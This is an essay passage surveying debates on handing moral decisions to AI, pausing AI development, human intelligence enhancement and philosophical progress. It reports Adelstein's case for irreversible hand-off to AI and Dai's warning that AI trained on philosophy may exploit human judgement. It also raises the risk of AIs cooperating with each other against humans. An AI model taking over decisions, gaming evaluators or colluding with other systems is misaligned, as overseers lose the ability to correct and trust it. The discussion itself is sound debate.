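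Dai replied that a nearly ideal future may require people to solve several problems, and that failing at any one of them could lose most of the value. In his example, the chance of solving one problem after x years is 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10), which is 50 percent at the start, 75 percent after ten years and 87.5 percent after twenty. The second decade helps less than the first, as MacAskill would expect. But if people must solve four such problems, the chances of solving them all are about 6, 32 and 59 percent. The second decade then adds slightly more than the first, and going from six months to a year adds only about one percentage point.

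Dai chose the function to illustrate a possibility, and real pauses may work differently. But it shows that an assumption can hold for each problem separately and still fail for all of them together. If real pauses do work this way, a one-month pause would be useful mainly because it could lead to a longer one, but people who had achieved little in the first month might see no reason to continue.

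### Tool, adviser or decision-maker

How much of the work is left to people also depends on what they use AI for. Suppose a commission has to decide whether settlers may create 100 billion lives that are only slightly good for the people who live them. The commission could use AI in three ways.

- **Research tool.** AI searches the literature, checks the logic of arguments and drafts objections. Philosophers choose the questions and reach the conclusions. If people still do a fifth of the work, 1,000 years shrinks only to about 200.
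- **Adviser.** AI tells the commission which view it finds most convincing and why. The members need enough time to understand the advice and accept or reject it.
- **Decision-maker.** In a hand-off, AI itself decides whether the settlement may go ahead. The human share could be close to zero.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think carefully designed AI advice could greatly improve on unaided human judgement, even about ethics and politics, but they see a danger that leaders will ignore it. Officials could already get better advice from impartial experts, but they often choose advisers for loyalty or shared ideology. AI advisers could also differ in whether they agree to help a politician pursue narrow personal interests, and in whether they confirm users' existing beliefs or encourage users to question them. Developers can influence these traits now through the documents that specify how their models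 should behave.

People who take an AI's advice can end up handing it their decisions without choosing to. If a commission has accepted the AI's last 500 recommendations and has one day to consider the next, it has little control left except the right to refuse. That right still matters, because the members could use it to stop a catastrophic decision.

### The case for hand-off

Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) that people should go further than taking AI's advice and eventually let it make most high-stakes decisions. He wants this role to go to AI that thinks hard about ethics and changes its values in response to good arguments. He expects such systems to surpass people in intelligence and speed, and also in virtue, because developers can aim directly at honesty and compassion, while evolution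 did not select humans for goodness. Adelstein says that Claude isn't coherent enough to be president, but that if it were, he would probably prefer its decisions to those of most presidents. He also thinks some future threats could require a response faster than any human can give.

Adelstein doubts that advice would be enough because he expects people to ignore conclusions they dislike. Almost all sentient beings are wild animals, for example, but most people have never thought about their suffering. He doubts that many would care even if a superintelligence told them it mattered a great deal. He also expects people to refuse to create an enormous population of barely happy lives, even if they learned that doing so was right.

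Adelstein compares three kinds of future. In the best, civilisation uses its resources according to the correct values. In a compromise future, it uses them in a way that many reasonable moral views rate highly. In an unguided future, as today, nobody directs most resources towards any moral aim. He guesses that the compromise future has less than 10 percent of the value of the best, and the unguided future less than 10 percent of the value of the compromise.

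If the best future scores 100, the unguided one therefore scores less than 1. A hand-off with a 5 percent chance of the best future would score 5 on average, even if every other result scored 0. So on these guesses, hand-off would be the better choice even if it usually failed. But a failed hand-off could score below 0, for instance if the AI created vast numbers of suffering minds. If every failure scored −10, the average would fall to −4.5.

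Adelstein does not propose a gamble like that. He sets six conditions for handing over most critical decisions.

- People have strong evidence that the AI has no hidden motives.
- It is good at philosophy, as judged by professional philosophers and by benchmarks.
- It is willing to revise its values.
- Its preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
- It is intelligent enough for the decisions it would make.
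- It has done well at lower-stakes work, such as running a company.

Before a full hand-off, there would be a period in which people made most of the important decisions in consultation with AI.

If there are moral facts, the AI would act on them. If there are none, it would act like a parliament in which each moral theory has seats in proportion to the number of people who would hold it after ideal reflection. In Adelstein's example, the total view gets 50 percent of the seats, the critical-level view 20 percent, and person-affecting views 30 percent. Person-affecting views typically hold that creating a happy person does not in itself make the world better.

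Hand-off could happen through ordinary politics. If digital minds deserved political rights and got them, they could soon outnumber human voters. Adelstein cites Bostrom's rough estimate that there could be a quadrillion digital minds for every human, and argues that keeping humans in charge would disenfranchise far more beings than hand-off would. The argument depends on the digital minds being sentient, which people may not know when they have to decide. MacAskill and Moorhouse also object that giving every copy of an AI a vote would hand power to whichever systems copied themselves fastest.

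Adelstein is open to a compromise in which humans keep full control of the solar system and AI decides what to do with everything beyond it. Most people care little about distant galaxies, so he thinks this could satisfy both ordinary morality and the best moral theory. To stop one company or government from seizing power through the AI it builds, he suggests an international project, or a rule that AIs from different developers must agree before they get control.

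### Doubts about hand-off

Moorhouse questioned Adelstein about these plans on Forethought's podcast. One of them was to have AI design the tests for better AI philosophers, which could then design tests for the next generation. Moorhouse was sceptical that this would work well enough. An examiner with a blind spot will tend to approve candidates that share it. Even if each round had a 95 percent chance of selecting a better philosopher, ten rounds would all succeed only about 60 percent of the time. The two also discussed whether people could recognise philosophy beyond their own competence.

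Another plan, similar to the comparison of models that a commenter had proposed to Dai, was to train AIs with different rules for reasoning and see whether they agreed. But developers might reject moral reasoning whose results seem weird to them, and participants discussed whether this would lock in something mediocre. The AIs might then agree because developers had removed every system that disagreed.

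Adelstein's essay proposes asking an AI whether it has discovered a moral fact or merely come to like an idea, once people have good evidence that it is competent at philosophy. The plan therefore depends on that evidence. A benchmark built from questions that philosophers already agree on would show little about the AI's competence on the questions they dispute.

If people are as unwilling to accept moral advice as he thinks, hand-off will also be harder to achieve, because people who would reject an AI's conclusions have little reason to give it the power to act on them. Adelstein replies that people already leave the future to later generations whose values will differ from their own, and that a chief executive may choose a more capable successor even if they disagree on some things. The comparison with later generations is limited, because people raise and educate their children and cannot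 stay in charge forever.

He also argues that unfamiliar values are not a drawback specific to hand-off. Human values will change drastically over long periods unless somebody locks them in, which he thinks would be terrible. That is a good reply to anyone who hopes to keep today's values for a million years. But slow change gives each generation a chance to object, while a hand-off could bring the same amount of change before the people alive today understand it.

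Hand-off could go badly for humans even if the AI made no philosophical mistakes. Suppose careful reasoning leads every agent to care only about its own interests, but to cooperate with others powerful enough to help it in return. The AIs would then cooperate with one another but not with humans, who would have given up the power that made them worth cooperating with.

Keeping hand-off reversible would offer some protection, because people could take back control from an AI that reasons badly. But they could also overrule an AI that reasons well and reaches an unwelcome conclusion, which is the situation that led Adelstein to prefer hand-off to advice. Forethought's summary of the podcast describes the alternative, irreversible hand-off, as "tie ourselves to the mast", after Odysseus, who had his sailors bind him so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

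### What MacAskill and Dai would do without a long pause

In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) urged the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good, to work on neglected parts of the transition to advanced AI. In the discussion that followed, someone considering a grant programme for AI and philosophy asked which of three positions was closest to MacAskill's.

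- Asking AI to solve these problems has a real chance of ending in moral catastrophe, perhaps more than 10 or even 50 percent. A sane world would pause AI for decades, but ours won't, so the best option is to make AI better at philosophy and hope that is enough.
- Aligned AI will not corrupt people's values by accident. If everyone gets a share of the reachable universe and can trade with others, the result will be close to the best possible.
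- People should hand the philosophy over. AI that matches the best human philosophers on familiar questions should handle unfamiliar ones no worse than humans would, and today's political leaders are far below that standard.

In the exchange, MacAskill favoured slowing the intelligence explosion, and especially pausing when AI reaches human level. He also wanted developers to train AI on these problems so that it could help with them months earlier, and wanted governments to arrange for the most important decision-makers to listen to the results. His views don't exactly match any of the positions above. They are close to the practical advice in the first, but he was more hopeful about short pauses.

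Dai warned that such training could backfire badly. People can assess progress on these problems only by their own judgement, and exploiting that judgement may be easier for an AI than making real progress. He also asked what would happen if leaders couldn't or shouldn't trust the AI's results.

Dai's first choice was to pause AI and enhance human intelligence. The person planning the grant programme then asked him what AI should work on if that proved impossible and he had $1 billion to spend on AI labour at the critical time. Dai said it would depend on what the AI was good at and how well aligned it was. But he had recently concluded that humans are terrible at strategy as well as philosophy, so good strategic advice might be even more important than good philosophy. By strategy he meant choosing overall goals and plans. He expected AI companies to train their systems to carry out concrete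 tasks anyway. If the AI was strategically competent, he would begin by asking it which questions he should be asking and what else he should do with the money.

This plan has an advantage over going straight to philosophy, because a good strategist might warn people that AI wasn't ready for philosophy or advise them to try again to arrange a pause. People could also check some of its shorter-term forecasts. But nobody can rerun history to test a grand strategy, so judging one would involve much of the same difficulty as judging philosophy. Dai added that leaders and the public might not think to ask such questions, or might not believe the answers. Different people could also get very different answers, and he wondered what xAI's Grok was telling Elon Musk about philosophy.

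### Prizes, grants and a head start for philosophy

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, held an essay competition in 2024 on automating wisdom and philosophy. The competition produced the essay that defined philosophical reasoning as a way of finding valid divisions in a body of data.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, a later and larger effort with a different emphasis, offered about $8–10 million for AI that would improve forecasting and sound reasoning. The philanthropic funder expected typical grants of $100,000 to $1 million, for projects lasting six months to two years. It reasoned that AI companies already have an incentive to remove obvious errors, such as invented court cases, but may leave subtler biases that don't hurt sales. It therefore wanted tools that check facts, analyse arguments or trace a claim to its source, and tests of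 whether models can accurately estimate their own reliability and explain their answers. One test would ask a model to justify an answer, then change the factor it cited and check whether the answer changed.

Tools like these could help philosophers, but the programme wasn't mainly about philosophy. Coefficient Giving expected to fund more work on forecasting, where researchers can compare a prediction with what happened. It stopped taking applications in early February 2026. Later that month it announced it was closing its Forecasting Fund and would support fewer of the proposals than planned.

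Other proposals would prioritize philosophy and strategy over other AI abilities. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest collecting high-quality data, writing well-defined questions and building software that helps models work through them, so that AI can help with a problem before people have to decide about it. Even a few months could matter, because if the amount of AI work on philosophy grew 25-fold a year, starting three months earlier would mean having 2.2 times as much of it on any later date. Adelstein wants developers to speed up AI research on humanity's overall strategy. He also wants the documents that shape their models' characters to commit the models to following the true moral theory if there is one, and a reasonable compromise between theories if there isn't.

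## Delaying AI to make people more capable first

Dai regards handing philosophy to AI as a fallback. He would prefer the world to stop developing more advanced AI for decades and use the time to make people more capable. He suggests decades because he thinks defending people against AI-powered manipulation may require solving metaphilosophy, which could take several decades or more, judging by metaethics and the philosophy of mathematics.

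Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares want much the same thing, mainly so that people can solve alignment. In *Why would making humans smarter help?* (2025), part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that the problem is solvable in principle, but that today's researchers can't reliably tell a real solution from one that only seems to work. Alchemists had the same trouble when they thought they had learned to turn lead into gold. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI could provide the answer, because a system clever enough to find it would already be dangerous and nobody could check what it proposed. They think people a step or two smarter than Einstein might learn to notice their own rationalisations and stop being overconfident. Such people would still need years or decades to do the work, so the AI companies would have to shut down first.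 Yudkowsky and Soares are unsure that enhancement would succeed and recommend exploring other options as well.

### Ways to raise human ability

*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* surveys ways to make people much more intelligent. Its author, who works on human enhancement and writes as tsvibt, wants to create many people whose cognitive ability is seven standard deviations above average. That is an IQ of about 205, since one standard deviation is 15 IQ points. Only about one person in a trillion would reach that level naturally, and roughly 100 billion people have ever lived, so probably nobody has.

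| Route | How it would work | Estimated gain | Time to effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | Parents choose the embryo with the best genetic score | About 6 to 12 IQ points from ten embryos, with good scores | 20–25 years after birth |
| Repeated selection or editing before birth | Laboratories combine or edit genes over several rounds, then produce a baby | About 50 IQ points | Some years of research, then 20–25 years |
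| Gene editing in adults | Doctors change gene variants in living brain cells | At most 30 to 45 IQ points | Unknown, but no child has to grow up |
| Brain emulation | Engineers scan a brain, simulate it and improve the software | No estimate | Unknown |
| Drugs | Chemicals alter how an adult brain works or learns | Very small for existing drugs | Immediate for existing drugs |
| Brain links | Electrodes connect parts of a brain, or two brains | No estimate | After large improvements in implants |

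Evolution gives some reason to doubt that intelligence is easy to increase. If a simple change made people cleverer without drawbacks, it would probably already have spread through natural selection. But people can now tolerate drawbacks that their ancestors couldn't, such as needing more food to fuel the brain.

Adult gene editing would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but it would come too late for many genes that shape the brain during childhood. Editing tools also damage DNA, and the changes would never reach many brain cells. The estimate of 30 to 45 points is therefore an optimistic upper limit.

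The survey calls existing cognitive drugs "weaksauce". A more ambitious approach would look for signalling molecules that switch on whole networks of genes, as hormones do, and perhaps restore a child's capacity to learn in adults. Nobody knows whether this would work, and adult brains may have permanently lost some of the connections that made childhood learning possible.

The problem with linking a brain to a computer is that programmers don't know what computations would help someone think. Links between brain regions, or between two people, might do more because brain tissue can adapt to signals from other brain tissue. Current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, but linking regions of one brain would probably require more than a million to have a large effect. Linking two people might require about a hundredth as many. Current electrodes also kill more neurons than they record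 from.

If governments stopped AI companies but let brain emulation projects continue, they could end up with the kind of system they were trying to prevent. Researchers understand neural processes that take less than a second much better than the slower ones that thinking also depends on, so an emulation might only partly succeed. Even so, it might be a major advance in AI, and it could have distorted human values.

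### What embryo selection could achieve

Couples who use in vitro fertilisation often produce several embryos. A clinic could sequence each one, add up the small estimated effects of many gene variants on intelligence to get a polygenic score, and implant the embryo with the highest score.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, assumed that the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, half that of the general population. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 11.5 points. Choosing the best of two would add about 4 points, and the best of 100 about 19. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their work, compares the 11.5-point gain to the difference between a clerical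 and a professional job. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that embryo selection alone could have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years.

Researchers who used real polygenic scores found smaller gains. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimated in 2016–17 that choosing the best of ten embryos could add at most 9 IQ points through the common gene variants then under study. With the scores available at the time, and allowing for embryos that never lead to a birth, the estimated gain fell to less than one point. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* later simulated 100,000 families using deliberately generous assumptions about the scores' accuracy. Choosing the best of ten embryos gained about 6 points, roughly half the 2014 estimate.

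A gain of 6 points could still matter at the top of the range. Out of 100,000 children with an average IQ of 100, about 135 would score above 145. If selection raised the average to 106 without changing the spread, about 470 would. But the world already has millions of people above that level, so a programme of this size would add relatively few exceptional thinkers.

For a much larger gain, laboratories would have to repeat the selection before anyone was born. They would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and start again. Shulman and Bostrom suggested that each round might take six months or less. The estimate of about 50 points in tsvibt's survey assumes laboratories could raise a polygenic score by ten standard deviations. Scores that explain about 12 percent of the variation in IQ correlate with IQ at roughly one third,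 so IQ would rise by about 3.3 standard deviations, or about 50 points.

That calculation assumes the relationship holds far outside the range in which anyone has measured it. Polygenic scores also tend to predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers, partly because the scores pick up family background. If a score explained only 5 percent of the variation, the same method would give about 34 points. Both results are well short of the 105 points an average person would need to reach tsvibt's target.

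Scientists also can't yet make usable human eggs and sperm from stem cells. According to *Iterated embryo selection*, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first birth from such cells in the 2030s. Surveys found that only 13 to 28 percent of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Approval of in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was also low before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, but it rose dramatically afterwards.

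The children would then have to grow up. One commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* (2026) pointed out that a child born today would not be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years, which would be too late if human-level AI arrived within 15. The proposal had argued that having the technology ten years earlier would still reduce risk if AI were 40 to 50 years away. A long pause is supposed to provide the time needed. If laboratories produced the first children by repeated selection in 2036, those children would start work between 2056 and 2061 and might then need decades to make progress. An agreement to pause with a 1 percent chance of collapsing each year would have about a 60 percent chance of lasting fifty years.

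### Whether cleverer people would be better philosophers

tsvibt (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, defends enhancement with a "reversal test", an argument that Bostrom helped to develop. Making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity, and today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the safest one. More intelligence would therefore probably reduce the risk.

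The first premise is doubtful, because less intelligent people might build dangerous AI more slowly. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that intelligence is useful overall. To help with the problem Dai describes, enhancement would have to speed up philosophy at least as much as technology. If it doubled the rate of philosophical progress but tripled the rate of invention, philosophy would fall further behind technology.

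Dai has raised a similar concern about AI assistance. He observed that computers have helped first and most in areas people can describe mathematically, such as chess and scientific calculation, and expected moral philosophy to be among the last to benefit. Biological enhancement might help more evenly across fields because it would improve a brain that can already do philosophy. Still, enhanced ethicists would mostly lack experiments to learn from, unlike enhanced engineers.

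In a sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, tsvibt suggests that solving deep philosophical problems requires both high cognitive ability and other traits that nobody has identified. More intelligence would greatly help people who have those traits, but it would be a poor substitute for the traits in everyone else. If one person in a thousand had them, regardless of IQ, a programme that enhanced 100,000 children would produce about 100 much better philosophers and many thousands of people who were mainly better at other things.

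Some of those people might work on AI, which tsvibt accepts is a real danger. But tsvibt hopes that cleverer researchers would see the danger, because people find it harder to deceive themselves about things they understand well. Someone who knows how HIV spreads will recoil from a used needle even though the virus is invisible. This may be a good reason to expect enhanced people to take AI risk seriously. It is less encouraging about population ethics, where a person can understand every theory and never encounter a danger as clear as the needle.

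Yudkowsky and Soares's hope for well-calibrated geniuses has the same limitation. People learn how much to trust their confidence by discovering that they were wrong, and philosophers seldom get that chance.

Wei Dai also doubts that enhancement would correct some of the flaws that led him to propose a Long Self-Correction. One is the role of status games in morality. He points out that people usually lose status by admitting to such motives, so they avoid the subject. He thinks this may be impossible to fix, whatever other technical or philosophical advances people make. Smarter people could compete for status in the same way, with better arguments.

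Some people argue that humanity needs wisdom and better values more than intelligence, but tsvibt replies that judgement and wisdom are themselves difficult cognitive tasks. Even good values depend on understanding, and persuading a society to adopt them is another hard problem. This is plausible, but the same reply would work against almost any objection, because any obstacle can be described as a problem that needs more intelligence. It doesn't show that a lack of intelligence is what holds philosophy back.

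For Dai's purposes, though, the plan could be worthwhile even if enhancement worked less well than hoped, because ordinary philosophers would have several more decades to work and nobody would have to make permanent decisions in the meantime. Yudkowsky and Soares depend more on enhancement working, since they believe that people with today's abilities are nowhere near solving alignment.

### Whether anyone would wait that long

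The best-known public call for a pause was for a much shorter time than the roughly 25 years a newborn would need to become a researcher. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, urged AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. It did not call for a pause on AI development in general, and the leading companies did not stop.

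In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised that the most capable AI models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. They promised to cooperate on safety but did not agree to pause or limit AI development.

The open letter proposed that developers use the six months to agree on shared safety protocols. They could have done so and resumed training even if philosophers had made no progress. Dai sees this problem in pause campaigns that focus on AI takeover. A short pause could still be the first of the several pauses he has suggested.

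A pause of several decades would probably require an international ban. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares this with two weaker arrangements. A leading company could stop on its own, but only until a competitor caught up, and current leads are a few months at most. A single government could impose a longer moratorium, but it might exempt military projects, which would move AI development into more secretive settings. An international ban could avoid both problems if inspectors could enforce it everywhere.

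Bostrom worries that such a ban would never end, or that the institutions enforcing it would become totalitarian. Computer hardware and algorithms might also keep improving during the pause. Developers could make a sudden leap in AI capabilities when the pause ended, giving the world no chance to adapt to the systems in between. A fifty-year pause would allow far more of this progress than a six-month one, unless the ban also covered computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose. Bostrom thinks a more limited agreement could reduce some of these risks. For example, the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest AI centres were idle. That could give researchers time to work on urgent safety problems, but it would not be long enough for a new generation to grow up.

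### Bostrom's case against a long delay

Bostrom argues that even a well-run pause could be bad for most people alive today, because about 170,000 of them die every day and superintelligence might be able to cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building it to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. The patient may do well to wait for a better surgeon, but could die while waiting.

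His simplest model assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence succeeded, their annual risk of death would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it failed, everyone would die at once. Launching it immediately would raise average life expectancy if the risk of extinction was below about 97 percent, because even a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years averages out to 42 years. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

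The next model lets people wait while researchers make AI safer. It has four inputs:

- m₀, the annual death rate before superintelligence, which is 1/40
- m₁, the annual death rate after a successful launch, which is 1/1,400
- p₀, the risk that an immediate launch would kill everyone
- r, the rate at which safety research reduces that risk

The wait that gives people the longest expected lives is

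t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Suppose the initial risk is 50 percent and researchers reduce it by a tenth each year, which makes r about 0.105. The best wait is then 9.4 years. With an initial risk of 20 percent, it is only about eight months.

In both cases, people would launch once the risk of extinction had fallen to about 18.6 percent. Another year of research would then reduce it by about two percentage points, which would no longer make up for the chance of dying during the year and missing the launch. The table applies the same model, with an initial risk of 50 percent, to the longer delays that enhancement might require.

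| Wait before launch | Risk of extinction at launch | Chance that a person alive now survives until launch | Average remaining years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% | 700 |
| 9.4 years | 18.6% | 79% | 910 |
| 30 years | 2.1% | 47% | 670 |
| 50 years | 0.3% | 29% | 430 |

If people alive today waited 50 years for superintelligence instead of 9.4, they would lose more than half of their expected remaining years. But they would still expect more than 400 years, compared with 40 if nobody ever built it.

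Bostrom then makes the model more realistic in several ways. If people value the future 3 percent less for each year they have to wait, the best delay in the 50 percent case rises to 11.3 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best delay falls to 6.7 years. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include much longer delays, some lasting centuries, but mostly where the initial risk is high and safety research reduces it very slowly.

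A further version allows the speed of safety research to change over time. Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest just after they have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then test the system itself and use its help. Progress would slow as they solved the easier problems. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On this view, a long pause before such a system exists would come when each year of safety research achieves relatively little. Supporters of enhancement instead expect progress to be slow for a generation and to speed up once more capable researchers start work.

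Much of the criticism concerns whose interests the model counts, since it gives no weight to people who would exist only if humanity survived. If the aim is to give humanity the best chance of a long future, the second column of the table matters most and a 50-year wait is the best of the four options, provided that the pause itself doesn't cause a catastrophe. The reachable galaxies lost in that time would barely affect the comparison. In an earlier timing model, the acceptable risk also depended on perspective. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that people who cared only about their own survival should accept a higher risk.

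Other critics doubt that the model represents even people alive now. Many people want their children to have good lives and the world to continue after they die, and an average of remaining years of life leaves these wishes out. Bostrom's reasoning implies that older people should generally favour an earlier launch than younger people. But in *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, calls acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65.

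Bostrom has replied that he doesn't consider this perspective correct and wouldn't endorse it overall. He thinks it could be one part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth working out separately. He also doesn't regard the 97 percent figure as an acceptable risk, since it comes from a model that leaves out how people feel about gambling with their lives. The paper says its analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

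Dai could accept the whole calculation and still want a longer pause. The only disaster in the model is extinction at launch, so a launch counts as a success even if the survivors permanently adopt terrible values. Bostrom says that the moral status of digital minds, infinite ethics and several questions in decision theory are important, but he sets them aside. They are among the questions that Dai thinks people need time to answer.

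Better medicine could bring the two sides closer together. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment, developed within five years and without superintelligence, that slows age-related decline by 90 percent. If death rates fell by the same proportion, the last 45 years of a 50-year wait would carry about the same risk of dying as 4.5 years at today's rates, and the whole wait about the same risk as 9.5 years. A 50-year pause might then be reasonable even for people who cared only about their own lives. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely such a treatment is, but he thinks it more plausible if advanced AI is still several decades away.

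## How fast philosophy advances, and how much of it is needed

A fifty-year pause would be long enough for Dai's purposes only if people could answer the important philosophical questions in that time. How long they need depends on how fast philosophy advances and how many answers a good future requires.

### Chalmers's test of progress

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers thinks philosophy has obviously made some progress and asks why it hasn't made more. He measures progress by "collective convergence to the truth". Applying this measure would mean listing the questions that philosophers considered most important at some past date, such as 1809, working out how much more philosophers agree on the right answers now, and doing the same for mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. The questions have to come from the past because disagreement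 is part of what makes a question seem important today.

Nobody surveyed philosophers in 1809, but Chalmers makes a rough comparison between progress in philosophy and in mathematics. In 1900 David Hilbert listed 23 mathematical problems, and by 2014 mathematicians had clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven more. Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy* in 1912, and philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in it. The comparison is a little unfair to philosophy, because Hilbert wanted problems that were hard but within reach, while Russell was introducing readers to questions that had already lasted for centuries.

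Chalmers traces the difference to the kind of argument each field can use. Mathematicians start from axioms that hardly anyone disputes, while nearly every philosophical argument for a strong conclusion has a premise that opponents can reject without giving up much. When philosophers meet an argument against their view, they deny whichever premise they have to and end up with a more sophisticated version of the same view.

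Philosophers are better at agreeing that some specific claim is false. Chalmers's example is the claim that knowledge is justified true belief, which cases like Carlsmith's stopped clock count against. But even this agreement is weaker than he suggests, since 24 percent of philosophers asked about the analysis of knowledge in a 2020 survey still favoured justified true belief.

Some philosophers think people aren't clever enough to answer the big questions. Peter van Inwagen argues that the lack of progress suggests human intelligence isn't far above the level philosophy requires. Since it would be a strange coincidence if it were only just sufficient, he concludes that it is probably below that level. Chalmers replies that people seem to be only just clever enough for advanced mathematics and science, so the coincidence isn't so unlikely. He considers the matter open. He also suggests that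 major progress might become possible once philosophers reach a certain level of sophistication. The rate so far would then be a poor guide to the next few centuries.

### What philosophers believe

*2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* describes two surveys of professional philosophers by Chalmers and David Bourget. In 2009, 931 philosophers answered 30 questions (a response rate of about 47 percent), and in 2020, 1,785 answered at least 50 questions each (23 percent). The later survey covered many more departments, so PhilPeople, which hosts the results, compares the 2009 group with the 648 respondents from 100 similar departments. The table shows the percentage who accepted or leaned towards one answer only.

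| Question | Answer | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there moral facts? | Moral realism | 56.4 | 59.9 |
| | Moral anti-realism | 27.7 | 25.8 |
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | 31.4 | 31.2 |
| | Take only the opaque box | 21.3 | 20.1 |
| Which moral theory is right? | Deontology | 25.9 | 22.5 |
| | Consequentialism | 23.6 | 21.3 |
| | Virtue ethics | 18.2 | 18.2 |

Consequentialists judge acts by their results. Deontologists think some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results, and virtue ethicists start from what a person of good character would do. The remaining philosophers gave another answer, skipped the question or didn't know enough about it.

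Support for moral realism among philosophers rose 3.5 percentage points in eleven years. At that rate it would reach 90 percent in about 95 years, but chance differences in who replied could account for a change this small. None of the three moral theories gained support. Among the philosophers who answered both surveys, the balance between the two sides on Newcomb's problem did not change.

PhilPeople also measures the "swing" towards each answer, which is the change in its support relative to the average for all answers to the same question. This corrects for cases where every answer gains or loses support together. The largest swing on any question was 7.5 points, which is smaller than the effect of changing the order of two questions in the 2020 survey. One asked about diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and the other asked about pushing a man off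 a footbridge to stop the trolley. Among philosophers who picked a side, the share willing to divert the trolley differed by about 12 points depending on which question they saw first.

Specialists sometimes agree more than other philosophers do, but it is hard to tell whether they know better. Of 48 decision theorists, 73 percent would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and 21 percent would take one. Dai thinks taking both boxes is a mistake, so he would see growing agreement on it among these experts as a step backwards. Among specialists in the philosophy of religion, 78 percent of those who took a position believe in God, compared with 17 percent of other philosophers. Many of these specialists probably chose the subject because they already believed.

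The surveys span only eleven years, a short time in a field with such old questions, and they mostly reached philosophers in the English-speaking analytic tradition. They are much stronger evidence that the rate of agreement is low now than that it will stay low.

### Why optimists read the record differently

In *Philosophical Progress* (2017), Daniel Stoljar defends a "reasonable optimism", arguing that philosophers have solved a fair number of their big questions. He thinks people overlook this because they confuse a question with its topic. After philosophers answer one question about the mind, they turn to a related open question, so the topic looks as unsettled as before. Descartes, for example, argued in 1637 that no machine could arrange words to reply sensibly to whatever someone said to it. That question has an answer now, but people still disagree about whether such a machine could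 be conscious.

Many of philosophy's successes are also now credited to the sciences that grew out of it, such as physics, psychology, linguistics and economics. Chalmers accepts that this partly explains why philosophers agree less than scientists do. But the new sciences have often left the original questions open. Psychologists, for example, have learned much about how people think without settling how the mind is related to the body.

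In the 2020 survey of philosophers, 47 percent said there had been a little philosophical progress, 42 percent said a lot, and only 4 percent said none. Chalmers counts clearer concepts, better arguments and the discovery of new positions as progress. These would help a government that has to choose between 100 billion lives with a welfare of 0.5 each and 10 billion with a welfare of 3 each. But if philosophers have only refined the dispute between the total and critical-level views, the government may be no closer to knowing which population is better.

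The way philosophers work may also limit how much extra effort would help. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) points out that philosophers have broken the big questions into ever smaller technical ones, as if they could rely on one another's findings, yet many doubt that anyone should accept a philosophical conclusion because an expert says so. Scientists can use a colleague's measurement without repeating the experiment. If every philosopher has to judge every argument personally, doubling the number of philosophers will fall well short of doubling the rate of progress.

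### What moral progress shows

Moral history looks more encouraging than the surveys. Over the last few centuries, people in much of the world have turned against slavery and come to support democracy and equal rights for women. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill accept these as improvements but think they are only weak evidence that people will eventually find the right values.

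One problem is that people judge history by values they got from that history. If authoritarian powers had won the Second World War or the Cold War, people today might see the spread of authoritarian values as progress. Outside pressure can also make values converge. In 1890, after years of pressure from the US government to end polygamy, the president of the Mormon Church announced a divine revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Liberal values may also have spread because they suit modern economies, in which case they could lose that advantage once human labour has no economic value.

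Even if past moral progress came from a process that tracks the truth, that process might not work on the questions ahead. Women, workers and enslaved people organised, protested and argued for their own rights. Chickens can't do this, and people kill about 200 million of them every day. Developers could design digital minds that never complain about their treatment. Population ethics is harder still, because people who will never exist can't object to not being created.

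Some moral views even imply that things have got worse. On the total view, the decline in family size may have been an enormous loss. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the United States would now have more than a billion people if American women had kept having at least four children each, as they did until the late nineteenth century. Few people think of the decline as a moral failure, so if the total view is correct, then after centuries of reform people are still almost unaware of one of their largest mistakes.

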